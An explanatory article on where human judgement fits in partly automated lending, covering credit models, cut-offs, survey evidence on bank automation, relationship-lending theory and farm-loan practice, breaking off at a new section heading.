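# Which credit decisions need human judgement in partly automated lending

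## How a loan is decided and where a person can take part

Underwriting means assessing an application for credit and deciding whether to lend and on what terms. For most of the history of banking, a person did this, often someone who had met the applicant. Lenders now give much of the work to a credit model, which estimates the risk of default or recommends a decision. The model may be a simple scorecard, a statistical formula or a machine-learning system. Most lenders still involve people in some applications, but bankers, regulators, economists and borrowers' advocates disagree about which applications those should be.

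People who call for "human judgement" in lending can mean quite different jobs, done at different moments and for different purposes, which explains part of the disagreement. Following one application from start to finish makes the differences easier to see.

### One application, from intake to notice

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for a one-year loan of $50,000 to support a second shop until it covers its own costs. At intake, she states the amount and purpose, provides tax returns and bank statements, lets the bank check her credit record, and probably signs a personal guarantee, which makes her liable if the business cannot repay the loan. She may do all this on a website or in person with a loan officer.

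The bank then confirms the shop owner's identity, compares the sales she claims with the deposits in her account, and buys reports from credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records. These checks produce hard information, which a lender can record as numbers and anyone can read in the same way. A loan officer who saw her keep the shop going through a bad winter has soft information, which is difficult to put into numbers and loses meaning when passed to someone else. If the owner has never borrowed, or has borrowed too little to have a reliable credit score, she has a thin file.

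Next, the credit model turns the hard information into a probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed within a stated period. A standard method is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight that the model's builders estimate from past loans. For a small firm, many of the facts concern the owner. *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2002) lists monthly income, debts, financial assets, time in a job, home ownership and past missed payments among the possible inputs. Some products of that period required little information about the business beyond an industry code and a checking account balance.

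A rule converts the score into an action. The main part of the rule is the cut-off, the score or default probability at which the decision changes from approval to refusal or to referral, which means passing the application to a person. A cut-off might lie where the bank breaks even. If the bank earns $2,250 above its cost of funds when the bakery repays and loses half the loan, $25,000, when it defaults, it breaks even when 2,250(1 − p) = 25,000p, where p is the probability of default. This puts p at about 8.3%. The $2,250 is 4.5% of the loan, the average margin over US government debt that Berger and colleagues found on business loans under $100,000 in 1995–1997. The $25,000 loss is invented for the example.

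Adding $1,000 of staff time for a person to study the file lowers the break-even point to about 4.6%. A bakery with a 6% chance of default is worth lending to if software decides, but the lender would lose money on average if a person must look first, unless that person can learn something that changes the estimate. On a loan of $500,000 with the same margins, the same $1,000 lowers the break-even point only from 8.3% to 7.9%. This largely explains why lenders automate small loans first.

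A person who makes or checks the decision traditionally works through the "five Cs" of credit. Capacity is the borrower's ability to repay out of income. Capital is the money the owner has put in, and collateral is the property the lender can take on default. Conditions are the purpose of the loan and the state of the borrower's industry and the economy. Character is the lender's judgement of the borrower's willingness to repay. Accounts and valuations cover much of this list, but a credit model can include character only through indirect evidence, such as a record of late payments. A person's departure from the model's recommendation, in either direction, is called an override.

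The same score or a loan officer may set the price. On a $50,000 loan with a 6% risk of default and a loss of half the loan if that happens, the expected loss is $1,500, and the interest has to cover this as well as funding and staff costs. The last step is the notice to the applicant. In the United States, the rules on refusals cover business credit as well as consumer credit. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains that where the law requires a statement of reasons, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, and a model that cannot produce them creates a compliance problem.

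### Four places for a person

The bank could have a loan officer decide without a model, by reading the file, meeting the applicant and weighing the five Cs. It could have the officer decide every application after seeing a model's recommendation. It could let software decide the clear cases and refer the rest to the officer, typically applications that score near the cut-off or trigger a warning. Or it could let software decide every application and have a person review only the decisions that applicants complain about.

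All four banks can truthfully say that a human is involved in their lending, but they will make different mistakes. If the model underrates the bakery's creditworthiness because a divorce damaged the owner's credit record three years ago, an officer who sees every application can catch the error. An officer who sees only referrals can catch it if the score falls in the referral range, and a complaints reviewer can catch it only if the baker complains instead of going to another bank.

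Now suppose the applicant's score is too generous because her record is clean and doesn't show what everyone on the street knows, that she is about to lose her lease. A complaints reviewer will never see the case, since nobody complains about an approval. A referral system may also treat the application as a clear case and approve it without sending it to an officer. The referral rule determines which of the model's errors a person has a chance to correct, so the choice of rule matters as much as the officer's skill.

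Banks differ in what they mean by a "human in the loop". The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), some meant only that someone would explain the decision to a customer who asked. This gives a person a smaller role than a complaints review does, because explaining a decision does not change it. Nine banks answered a question about human involvement in credit scoring. Four said that AI supported the decision without making it, one said that staff manually reviewed the AI's decisions, one said that no human was in the loop, and three chose "other". The banks reported these answers themselves, and the ECB did not check them as a supervisor would.

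### Three reasons for wanting a person

A lender may want a person to take part in a decision because that person knows something the model's inputs leave out and could make the decision more accurate. This reason applies to loans where hard information is thin and somebody at the lender has soft information. These are usually cases of relationship lending, which relies on what the lender has learned from repeated dealings with the borrower and the borrower's community. One example is a baker whose loan officer has known her for six years. The same reason does not justify sending her file to a stranger in a processing centre who reads the numbers the model has already used.

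Fairness to the applicant is a separate reason for human review. On this view, the lender owes a hearing to every applicant it refuses or offers poor terms, but not to the others. This applies equally to $500 on a credit card and $50,000 for a shop. Meaningful human review requires a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. The argument would still hold if reviewers were shown to predict default less accurately than models, although that finding would be relevant to how much discretion they should have.

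Answerability is another reason to involve a person, because someone may later have to justify the loan to an examiner, a court or the other lenders who took a share of it. Legal 500's commentary on corporate underwriting says that a credit file should be evidence "that someone who understood this borrower made this decision", and that no AI tool can supply this. On that view, large, unusual and contested loans need human judgement.

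Human oversight also has a weaker form, in which a named person answers for the system rather than for each loan. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) leans towards this form. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, set out the regulator's view of good practice in October 2026, including human oversight in proportion to risk and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. A bank could meet that standard without anyone reviewing the bakery's application.

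The three grounds therefore apply to different loans and need different evidence. Default rates can show whether officers know something useful, but not whether a refused applicant deserved a hearing or whether anyone at the bank could explain the decision two years later.

### From judgement to scorecards to machine learning

Before credit scoring, all lending relied on human judgement. Berger and colleagues distinguish three of these older methods for small firms: lending on financial statements, lending on collateral, and relationship lending. Only relationship lending relies mainly on soft information.

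Lenders first used scorecards for consumer credit, where loans are small, numerous and similar. From the late 1950s Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO score, sold lenders systems that gave points for each fact about an applicant and compared the total with a cut-off. Business loans seemed too varied for this, and their paperwork too irregular. Analysts then found that the personal credit history of a small firm's owner was a strong predictor of whether the firm would repay. Fair, Isaac introduced its first small business model in 1995, building it from more than 5,000 applications that 17 large US banks had received over five years.

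Banks used the new scores in different ways. Berger and colleagues combined a January 1998 survey of large US banks with data on the loans those banks made. They called a bank a "rules" bank if it bought its scores from a vendor and let them set loan terms and approve or reject applications automatically. A "discretion" bank built its own model and treated the score as one input among several when setting terms and deciding whether to lend. Among banks that scored loans under $100,000, about 53% used the scores to approve or refuse them automatically. Only one bank did so for loans between $100,000 and $250,000.

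The estimated effects of scoring after three years differed between the two types of bank. At a rules bank, the share of assets in small business loans rose by about as much as the whole sample average, prices rose by 0.37 percentage points, and the loans were riskier. At a discretion bank, the volume of lending showed no statistically clear change, prices rose by almost 2 percentage points, and the loans were less risky. The economists think rules banks used scoring to cut costs and so lent to marginal borrowers they would otherwise have refused, while discretion banks paid for extra information and judged risk more accurately.

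That interpretation is plausible and fits the break-even arithmetic above, but the study is weak evidence about the value of human judgement. The banks chose their own approach, so other differences between them may explain the results. The study measures risk by the rating each bank gave its own loans and has no record of whether borrowers later defaulted. It also uses "discretion" to cover both building one's own model and leaving the decision to staff. Its warning about substitution may be of more lasting value. According to the study, relationship lending is the method a bank is most likely to drop once it adopts scoring, because it uses a different kind of information. A bank that drops it may later have staff to refer cases to but nobody who knows the borrowers.

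Machine learning changed the scoring formula more than the lending process. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in the ECB's sample mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. A tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, so the weight of one fact can depend on another. For example, a short trading history might count heavily against a restaurant but hardly at all against a dentist. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment. The article also notes that regulators have not settled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, so surveys of "AI" can miss a good deal of older automation.

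### How automated lending is in 2026

The newest official evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the questions had changed. Most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms, four in five of which had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

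These figures show caution about agents but reveal little about ordinary credit models, since a scorecard that declines a card application in a second would not normally count as an agent. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports more direct evidence about decisions, from a mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives. In that survey, 10% said that AI already made credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale, and 76% expected it to within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, paid for the survey, so the forecast in particular may be too high.

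The ECB workshops remain the best central bank source on differences between kinds of loan, though Singh and colleagues themselves caution that 13 banks cannot represent the sector. The ECB found models making the decision only for small consumer loans, "sometimes" in one passage of its findings and "often" in another. For other loans, AI supported a human decision, with closer oversight for larger, riskier or more complex applications.

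The ECB did not report mortgages separately, but by its description people would decide them, because they are large retail loans. American practice is more mixed. Lenders commonly run a mortgage application through automated underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans, and staff then verify the documents that support the result.

Automatic approval of small business loans is more common at large banks and for smaller loans. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, uses data from 2022. It found that 28% of large banks would automatically approve a loan of $25,000, 11% would approve $250,000, and 1% would approve $1 million or more. Among banks of all sizes, fewer than one in thirty approved any small business loans automatically, excluding credit cards. A person would therefore most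 likely have decided on the bakery's $50,000 loan, at least in 2022.

Corporate loans still go to a credit committee, but some of the material it reviews may now come from AI tools. According to Legal 500's account of corporate underwriting, AI tools may have scored a company seeking a credit line in 2026, given it a risk rating and compared it with its peers before a banker calls. The account describes how this can happen without anyone deciding on it. A bank buys a tool to put borrowers' financial statements into a standard format. The tool starts to flag possible breaches of loan terms, then to draft parts of the credit memorandum. In time, the bank's risk ratings move with the tool's output, while its written credit policy stays the same. The committee still votes on every loan, but it may be voting on a summary without an easy way to see what was left out.

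## The case for a lender who knows the borrower in small business credit

The idea that a person may know something the model leaves out has its longest history and fullest theory in small business lending. Its main supporters are community bankers and the economists who study relationship lending. They hold that the best evidence about many small firms never gets into the file, and that a lender can gather it only by dealing with the owner over time. Under this theory, whoever gathers the evidence should also make the decision, which would rule out a common arrangement where a branch officer meets the owner but a model or a distant credit team decides.

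### What a small firm's records leave out

A large company publishes independently audited accounts, but a bakery owner gives the lender tax returns and figures that she or her bookkeeper prepared. In its survey of small business lending, the FDIC found that 8% of banks examined audited statements for most or all of their $25,000 loans, while 78% examined unaudited ones. Even for loans of $1 million or $3 million, only 41% usually examined audited statements.

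Her household and business money are also mixed. She may buy flour with her own credit card or skip paying herself in a slow month, and either choice makes the shop's accounts look healthier than the business is. Banks deal with this partly by examining the owner. At every loan size in the survey, more than 80% of banks checked personal credit scores for most of their loans. But a good record on her own debts is weak evidence that a second shop will find customers. The business also depends on her, so an illness can close a sound bakery. Few firms closely resemble hers, which makes it harder to build a model. A bank with 100,000 credit card customers has plenty of past cases to build one from, but it may have financed only a dozen bakeries that were opening a second shop.

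Adding questions to the application form would only partly fix this, as Liberti and Petersen (2018) explain in *Information*. An officer can score an owner's honesty from one to five, but the score is useful to a colleague only if both of them mean the same thing by a three. A form's questions also have to be fixed beforehand, and officers often don't know in advance which observation will matter. One may remember how the baker treated a supplier during a dispute, but see why it matters only years later, when she asks for a loan to change suppliers. Liberti and Petersen call the conversion of soft information into numbers "hardening", and argue that it always loses something.

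Liberti and Petersen give a historical example of useful information being lost when it is reduced to ratings. American credit agencies of the nineteenth century collected facts and rumours about merchants from local lawyers, bankers and traders. The agencies reduced these to two published ratings, one for net worth and one for general credit, and subscribers who paid extra could read the full report at the agency's office. Liberti and Petersen cite research by Carruthers and Cohen, which found that the full reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. The comparison is unusually direct because both were based on the same information. However, a modern model uses far more than two ratings, so it may lose much less.

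A relationship may also affect whether the borrower repays, apart from what the lender learns. Liberti and Petersen point out that a borrower with a long-standing loan officer would be defaulting on someone she knows. They cite a study by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales of mortgages larger than the value of the home, which found that borrowers felt less obliged to repay if the lender had sold the loan. If small business owners feel the same way, replacing the officer would make a borrower a slightly worse risk, and a more accurate model would not undo that. The evidence is about mortgages, though, and about how obliged people feel to repay, not whether they do.

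### Why the officer needs the power to decide

In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published two years later, Stein (2000) set out to explain why merged banks tended to cut their small business lending even though the loans they gave up seemed profitable on average. He quotes an earlier explanation by Berger, Demsetz and Strahan, that some borrowers depend on a bank's "intimate knowledge of the small business, its owner and its local market". Stein wanted to know why a large bank could not simply employ people with that knowledge.

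His answer starts from a strict definition of soft information as information that only the person who produced it can verify. A loan officer may come to believe that a company's president is honest, prudent and hardworking, and so the classic candidate for an unsecured "character loan", but the officer cannot prove any of this in a report to superiors.

Suppose the officer works in Little Rock and has two units of money and two possible borrowers. Each borrower is equally likely to be good or bad and can use up to two units. If the officer investigates and finds one good borrower and one bad one, he gives both units to the good one. If he learns nothing, he gives each borrower one unit. Write g(1) and g(2) for the return from a good borrower with one or two units, and b(1) for the return from a bad borrower with one. The borrowers differ half the time, so the expected gain from knowing which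 is which is:

Δ = ½ [g(2) − g(1) − b(1)]

The returns in this example are invented: g(1) = 10, g(2) = 16 and b(1) = 2. Knowledge of the borrowers raises the return from 12 to 16 whenever they differ, and Δ is 2. The officer in the model values a share of the return, so he investigates until more effort would no longer be worth it to him.

If head office can move money between towns, it may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and take the Little Rock budget. The Little Rock officer then has nothing to lend, and his research is wasted. If this happens in a quarter of the cases where his knowledge would have mattered, the gain from learning falls from 2 to 1.5, and he investigates less. He can't protect his budget by reporting that his borrowers are good, because head office knows he would say so even if they weren't. So a bank that takes away the officer's authority also learns less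 about its borrowers.

Local authority also has a drawback in the model, since money stays in Little Rock even when Tulsa has better borrowers. The result also reverses for hard information. An officer who can document his findings works harder under a head office, because a convincing file wins him a larger budget. Stein gives the home mortgage, where a tax return proves the borrower's income, as an example of lending that suits a large hierarchy. When information is between soft and hard, officers can document it only with effort, and they spend too much time doing so. The bank then receives reports that are "very well-documented, but ultimately not terribly informative".

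Stein's theory concerns a boss who moves capital between offices. Extending it to a credit model that decides one application at a time is an inference, though a natural one. The officer has no reason to visit the bakery if a cut-off settles its application whatever he has learned, but he has some reason if he can propose an override that someone might accept. This makes the value of officers hard to measure at a bank that automated years ago. A test there might show that officers add nothing to the model, but only because they stopped learning about borrowers once their views no longer affected decisions.

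The theory's weakest assumption is about motives. Stein assumes that loan officers want bigger budgets but put whatever money they get into the best loans available. A real officer may favour a friend or keep lending to hide an earlier mistake. Economists call this conflict between the officer's interests and the lender's an agency problem. Liberti and Petersen report that in the cases researchers had documented, officers' discretion did not improve decisions. In a study by Degryse and co-authors, soft information helped to predict default but the officers' discretionary actions did not. This is a problem for the theory because those officers had useful information and apparently failed to use it to make better decisions.

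The evidence on bank size is kinder to it. Stein reviews several studies from the 1990s:

- Cole, Goldberg and White found that standard measures from financial statements explained large banks' approvals better than small banks', and that small banks seemed to rely more on their impression of the borrower's character.
- DeYoung, Goldberg and White found that banks with more branches did less small business lending, even after allowing for the bank's size and age.
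- Berger and Udell found that large banks charged small firms about one percentage point less than small banks did and asked for collateral about 25% less often. Stein suggests that large banks were lending only to firms too strong to need much investigation.
- After mergers, according to Berger and co-authors, other local banks picked up many of the loans that the merged bank dropped. Sapienza found that a firm's credit quality did not affect its chance of losing its lender.

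The merger studies suggest that large banks were giving up sound borrowers as well as weak ones. The harm to those borrowers is less clear, since many found another bank, and Liberti and Petersen call the later evidence on this mixed. Stein accepts that the merger pattern alone does not show why large banks are at a disadvantage.

### What American banks report about their own lending

The FDIC's survey is a much newer and broader source on how banks divide this work. The FDIC approached 2,000 banks in 2022, and about 1,300 answered, more than a quarter of all banks in the country. The respondents were 1,190 small banks, with assets below $10 billion, and 120 large ones (FDIC, 2024). Each bank used its own definition of a small business, and most questions excluded credit cards and government-guaranteed loans.

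| Share of banks in the FDIC survey | Small banks | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker typically meets the applicant | 89% | 39% |
| Officer's assessment considered for most or all $25,000 loans | 81% | 44% |
| Officer's assessment considered for most or all loans of $1 million or $3 million | 96% | 78% |
| First-level approver can sign for $25,000 | 89% | 85% |
| First-level approver can sign for $1 million | 12% | 32% |
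| Credit bureau information ranked most important for a $25,000 loan | 11% | 59% |
| Bank uses a credit-scoring model for small business loans | 9% | 46% |

Small banks examine much the same numbers as large banks but make more use of soft information, such as the loan officer's opinion, the owner's experience and the state of the local market. The FDIC scored banks from 0, for never using any of the listed kinds of information, to 100, for using all of them on nearly every loan. For $25,000 loans, small banks averaged 54 on soft information and large banks averaged 35. On hard information, the averages were 58 for small banks and 54 for large banks.

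Approval authority only partly fits the theory. For a $1 million loan, the officer closest to the borrower is less likely to have the final say at a small bank than at a large one. Executives approved some small business loans at 76% of small banks and 42% of large ones, and board members did so at 62% and 9%. A $1 million loan is a big risk for a small bank, which explains the caution. But a small bank can move the decision above the loan officer and still leave it with someone who has met the applicant. At 95% of banks with assets under $500 million, someone who approves the loan typically meets the applicant, compared with 24% of banks with assets above $50 billion.

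The FDIC's survey defines automated underwriting as a model that produces a decision from numbers alone, without human discretion. It found that about one bank in ten had a system that could do this at least partly for loans other than credit cards, and that fewer than one in a hundred would automatically approve a $250,000 loan. These figures are four years old, and the FDIC expected wider use of lending technology by 2024 because another 22% of banks were discussing or developing it.

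### Need, habit and cost

Most banks keep people in charge of small business loans, but this does not prove that the loans need them. A bank that makes forty such loans a year has little reason to buy a scoring system, however accurate it is. The FDIC asked banks in its survey what discouraged them from using more financial technology in small business lending. Cost, including the cost of connecting new tools to old systems, was a large concern for 69% of them. Only 39% said the same of a lack of benefit to their way of doing business. The question covered all kinds of lending technology, including compliance tools, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what bankers think of credit models.

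Relationships may also matter more for winning customers than for judging them. Banks where no decision-maker meets the applicant tell their staff to build long-term relationships about as often as banks where one does. When the FDIC asked banks to name their advantages over competitors, 84% chose customer service and 81% chose established relationships between borrowers and staff. Only 47% of small banks and 49% of large banks claimed to assess risk more accurately. Small banks were more likely than large ones to say they were more able or willing to lend to marginal borrowers, by 38% to 11%, but willingness to lend to these borrowers is different from skill in picking the ones who will repay.

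When the FDIC asked banks which aspect of an application mattered most, about three-quarters or more of small banks chose the firm's financial position at every loan size, and no more than 2% chose qualitative factors, such as the business plan or the owner's experience. This is the most awkward result for the relationship view, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that character outweighs the accounts. It fits better with the more modest claim that personal knowledge settles the cases the accounts leave open. The FDIC also points out that an officer may need to know an industry to tell whether a firm's figures are good or bad, so soft information can affect the decision by shaping how the officer reads the accounts.

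Many large banks already have working models, yet, as the earlier figures showed, almost none would let a model approve $1 million, so old systems and low volumes can't fully explain their caution. They may believe that people judge larger loans better, they may worry about the greater loss from a mistake, or they may have too few similar past loans to build a model. Either of the last two reasons could lead a bank to keep a person in the decision even if that person predicted default no better than the software. The survey did not cover whether the loans were repaid, so it can't show which of these reasons apply.

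Automated models already use some of what a loan officer knows. Among banks with automated underwriting, the models at least sometimes used the applicant's earlier loans with the bank (at 75% of these banks), her deposit history (68%) and her overdrafts (62%). An officer who knows only that she has been a reliable customer for ten years may have little to add, but one who knows why she fell out with her business partner might have more.

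### How loan size, age and novelty change the case

Whether an officer's knowledge is worth paying for depends partly on the size of the loan. Suppose the model gives a group of applicants a 10% chance of default and, as before, the bank earns 4.5% of the loan on repayment and loses half of it on default. The bank would lose money on the group as a whole, so the model refuses them all. But suppose an officer can divide them into two halves, one with a 4% chance of default and the other with 16%. Lending to the safer half earns 2.32% of each loan, or 1.16% averaged over everyone the officer examined. On applications for $250,000 this comes to $2,900 each, well above the $1,000 cost of the officer's time. On applications for $25,000 it comes to $290, so the bank does better to let the model refuse them.

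With these invented numbers, the officer's review earns more than it costs on loans above about $86,000. If he has dealt with the applicant for years and needs only $300 of extra time, the threshold falls to about $26,000. A relationship can therefore justify personal judgement on a loan like the bakery's $50,000, where a newcomer's review would cost more than it brought in. The saving disappears when the officer leaves, because a new officer has only the records. Liberti and Petersen argue that high staff turnover pushes lenders towards hard information for this reason.

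The survey's support for personal contact is clearest for new firms, which have the shortest records. The FDIC found that 69% of small banks whose decision-makers meet applicants typically lent to start-ups, compared with 45% of small banks without such meetings. In a regression that accounted for several practices together, banks that met applicants were 19 percentage points more likely to lend to start-ups, while banks that treated credit scores as the most important factor for small loans were 14 points less likely. Bank size no longer made a significant difference in that regression, which suggests that a large bank with the same practices might be just as likely to lend to new firms.

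These are correlations, and banks may hold meetings because they want start-up customers. The survey also measured whether banks typically made start-up loans, but not how many of those loans failed. Among large banks, meetings made almost no difference to start-up lending. Taking part in the programmes of the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees part of a lender's loss, mattered instead. Of the large banks that made SBA loans, 59% lent to start-ups, compared with 25% of other large banks. A guarantee lets a bank afford a doubtful loan without assessing it any better, so personal judgement is only one way of getting credit to a new firm.

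A loan officer also has no long relationship with a firm that opened last month. Unless he already knows the owner, he has only an interview, a business plan and her account of her experience. That is much less than the knowledge Stein had in mind, although it may still be more than the file contains.

Unfamiliar businesses raise a different difficulty, because the officer may have as little relevant experience as the model. Someone who has financed bakeries for twenty years can judge a baker's plan but may have no idea whether a local drone maker will find buyers, even if the owner is honest. Banks appear to recognise this. In the FDIC survey, 85% took longer to review applications from industries they had little experience lending to, and 53% added levels of approval. A good earlier loan to the same borrower shortened the review at 73% of banks but reduced the number of approvals required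 at only 26%. The drone maker's application is best referred to someone who knows the industry, who may work far from the branch.

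## Farm loans and the use of local knowledge

A bank may refer the drone maker's application elsewhere because its officer doesn't know the industry. Specialist farm lenders usually know farming, but they find it hard to tell from one year's results whether a particular farmer is good at it.

### What sets a farm loan apart

A grain farm may receive most of its income once or twice a year. The farmer borrows in spring for seed, fertiliser and fuel, and can repay only after the harvest. A bakery takes in money every day and can make monthly payments, so its bank would notice trouble from a missed payment long before a farm lender learned that a crop had failed.

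Weather and prices affect neighbouring farms at the same time. A lender with 200 farm loans in one valley is much less diversified than it may look, because a single drought can hurt all 200 borrowers. Knowing each farmer better would not reduce this risk, so limits on lending to one district or crop are a decision for the lender's board.

Much of a farmer's wealth is in land, so someone who owns fields worth $3 million may struggle to find $50,000 in cash in a bad year. Because land is good collateral, a lender may be tempted to ask few questions about how the owner farms. If the farmer then has to sell the fields to repay the loan, the lender loses nothing, but the farm may not survive.

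Farm accounts can also mislead. Many American farmers use cash accounting, recording income when the money arrives and costs when they pay them. A farmer who stores the autumn crop until January and buys next year's fertiliser in December can show a loss for a good year. The Farm Credit Administration regulates the Farm Credit System, a national network of borrower-owned lenders. In its examination manual (2026), the agency calls for lenders to have guidance on correcting cash accounts and updating the value of assets listed at their original cost.

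### Two farms with the same loss

Suppose Ruth and Dan grow corn on neighbouring farms of equal size, and each reports a loss of $40,000 in a drought year. Each result is the sum of three parts:

profit = m + s + e

Here m is what the farmer's management would earn in an ordinary year, s is the effect of weather and prices on the whole district, and e is luck that affects one farm alone. The figures are invented.

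| | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in an ordinary year (m) | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Drought (s) | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Hailstorm (e) | −$30,000 | $0 |
| Result in the accounts | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |

Ruth and Dan both want a loan with payments of $35,000 a year. Ruth could afford this in an ordinary year, but Dan could not. A credit model with data on county harvests could estimate the cost of the drought and add it back to their profits, but it would then put each farmer's ordinary profit at $20,000 and refuse both loans.

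A loan officer who visited in August would see hail-shredded leaves on Ruth's corn, but also even rows and few weeds. On Dan's farm, which the hail had missed, he would see a thin, weedy crop. A neighbour might add that Dan has planted two weeks late for three years running. Visits can also mislead, since new machinery looks like good management but may only be a sign of debt.

More years of accounts would help, but slowly. Suppose ordinary-year profits differ between farmers with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the luck of a single farm has a standard deviation of $40,000 a year. Even if the lender can remove the shared shocks perfectly, the share of the variation in average profit over n years that reflects management is:

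20² / (20² + 40²/n)

This comes to 20% after one year, 50% after four and 71% after ten. Local knowledge is therefore most useful when a farmer has only a few recorded harvests or has recently changed how the farm is run.

### How American farm lenders decide

Federal rules require Farm Credit lenders to set measurable standards for judging whether an applicant has the "operational, financial, and management resources" to repay from cash flow. According to the Farm Credit Administration's manual, repayment should not depend on unusual events such as the sale of collateral. Ruth's land alone would not justify the loan, so the lender has to judge her as a manager, though the rules do not specify whether a person or a model should do this.

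The rules also give lenders a formal way to use local knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a lender to make a loan that misses a standard if the lender documents "compensating factors or extenuating circumstances" that establish repayment. The 2026 manual describes the same provision in terms of compensating strengths. A hailstorm that hit Ruth's farm but missed Dan's could be such a circumstance, if someone at the lender knew about it and wrote it down.

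The manual lists character as one of five credit factors and leaves each lender to decide how to analyse them. One of these lenders, Farm Credit of the Virginias, defines character in *Agricultural Lending Basics and the 5 C's of Credit* as experience in the field, connections and reputation in the community, and a stable job history and credit history. Elsewhere, it describes character as the applicant's management ability. Both definitions are broader than willingness to repay. They make sense for farms, where an honest borrower who plants late may still default, but considering "connections" may favour established families over equally capable newcomers.

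The manual limits the authority of the officer who has this knowledge. Lenders should set each employee's approval limit according to experience, expertise and performance, and might track how the loans each person approves turn out. Tighter limits are common for unsecured loans, specialised industries and borrowers outside the lender's territory. A loan committee, usually made up of the most experienced lending staff, handles significant exposures. No one person should handle a loan from start to finish, and someone other than the originating officer should verify the borrower's identity.

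These are sensible protections against fraud and favouritism, but they conflict with Stein's argument that officers learn more about borrowers when they control the decision. A personal approval limit is a compromise. An officer with such a limit still has a reason to visit farms, and the lender can adjust the limit as the results come in.

For smaller loans, Farm Credit lenders may use scorecards, including ones that decide automatically. According to the manual, these models typically rely on credit bureau data. Some also use financial statements or the size, age and type of the business. None of these inputs would directly reveal Ruth's hail damage. A scorecard could also wrongly approve Dan, whose credit record may be spotless because he has been borrowing against his land to pay his bills.

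Under the manual, each lender chooses a maximum loan size, a maximum total for each customer and a cut-off score, and specifies when a loan may need manual review. The manual sets no dollar amount at which a person must take over. The cut-off should correspond at least to the regulator's "Acceptable" class, a rating of 9 or better on the System's scale for probability of default. The lender should approve few loans below the cut-off, report those it does approve, and flag and monitor any overrides of automated decisions.

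The limit on the customer's total debt matters more for farms than it might for other borrowers. A farmer who already owes $2 million may want only $40,000 for a used baler, but the same harvest has to repay both debts. A lender that looked only at the new loan's size would leave the decision to the scorecard even though the borrower's whole business needed examining. A score may be enough for a farmer with little debt and steady income from a job in town. Farm Credit of the Virginias says it can make some decisions after reviewing little more than proof of income and a credit report.

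### Whether local people pick better farmers

Visits and references are worth paying for only if local people can tell Ruth from Dan. An experiment with potato growers in the Indian state of West Bengal from 2010 to 2013 gives unusually direct evidence on this. *Decentralized Targeting of Agricultural Credit Programs* (Maitra, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of local agent who selected borrowers for a microfinance lender. In 24 villages, the researchers drew a trader at random from those with at least 50 clients or more than three years' business there. In another 24, the elected village council nominated people of good standing who knew the farmers, and the researchers drew one of them as the agent.

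Each agent recommended 30 households that owned no more than 1.5 acres, and a lottery chose ten of them to receive loan offers. The first loans were for up to 2,000 rupees (about $40 at the time) and were due after four months. Borrowers who repaid could take a loan a third larger in the next round. The agent deposited 50 rupees for each borrower and got it back if the borrower stayed in the programme for two years. He also earned 75% of the interest that borrowers paid, and lost the job if more than half of them defaulted.

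The lottery let the researchers separate the effect of the loans from the agents' skill in choosing borrowers. They measured the loans' effect by comparing recommended households that won the lottery with those that lost. Comparing the losers with households the agents had not recommended showed what kind of households the agents chose.

Borrowers repaid 93% of loans under both schemes, and in both they planted more land and harvested more. But farm incomes rose by 20% to 30% where the agent was a trader and did not change noticeably where the agent was a council nominee. A lender that looked only at repayment would have judged the two kinds of agent equally good. Default rates therefore miss an important part of judgement, at least for a lender that also aims to make its borrowers better off.

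Traders chose somewhat more able farmers, but this explained at most 10% to 15% of the difference between the two schemes. Maitra and colleagues think what the agents did after the loan mattered more. A trader who buys potatoes from farmers earns more when they grow more, so he has a reason to tell them where to get cheaper or better inputs. A council nominee did not gain in this way and may have worried mainly about defaults, so he could have encouraged costly precautions such as extra pesticide. In an earlier draft, Maitra, Mitra and colleagues (2020) estimated that unit production costs fell by 6% for the traders' borrowers and rose by 2% for the nominees'. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible.

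If they are right, most of the traders' advantage came from helping borrowers, which does not require authority over the loan. A lender could let a model choose the borrowers and pay a trader to advise them. But the experiment did not test that arrangement. Traders may give their best advice to farmers they picked themselves and expect to buy from.

Selection seems to have mattered more when the alternative had no local selector. Maitra, Mitra and colleagues (2017), in *Financing Smallholder Agriculture*, compared the trader scheme with group loans in 24 more villages, where borrowers formed their own groups and were liable for one another's debts. Farm incomes rose by 22% under the trader scheme, while the group loans had a negligible effect. The researchers argue that traders picked productive, low-risk farmers and that the groups attracted a riskier mixture. The 2020 draft attributes at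 least 30% to 40% of the difference to selection. However, shared liability also changes how people behave after borrowing, so this comparison isolates the effect of selection less well than the one between traders and nominees.

### What neighbours report when money depends on it

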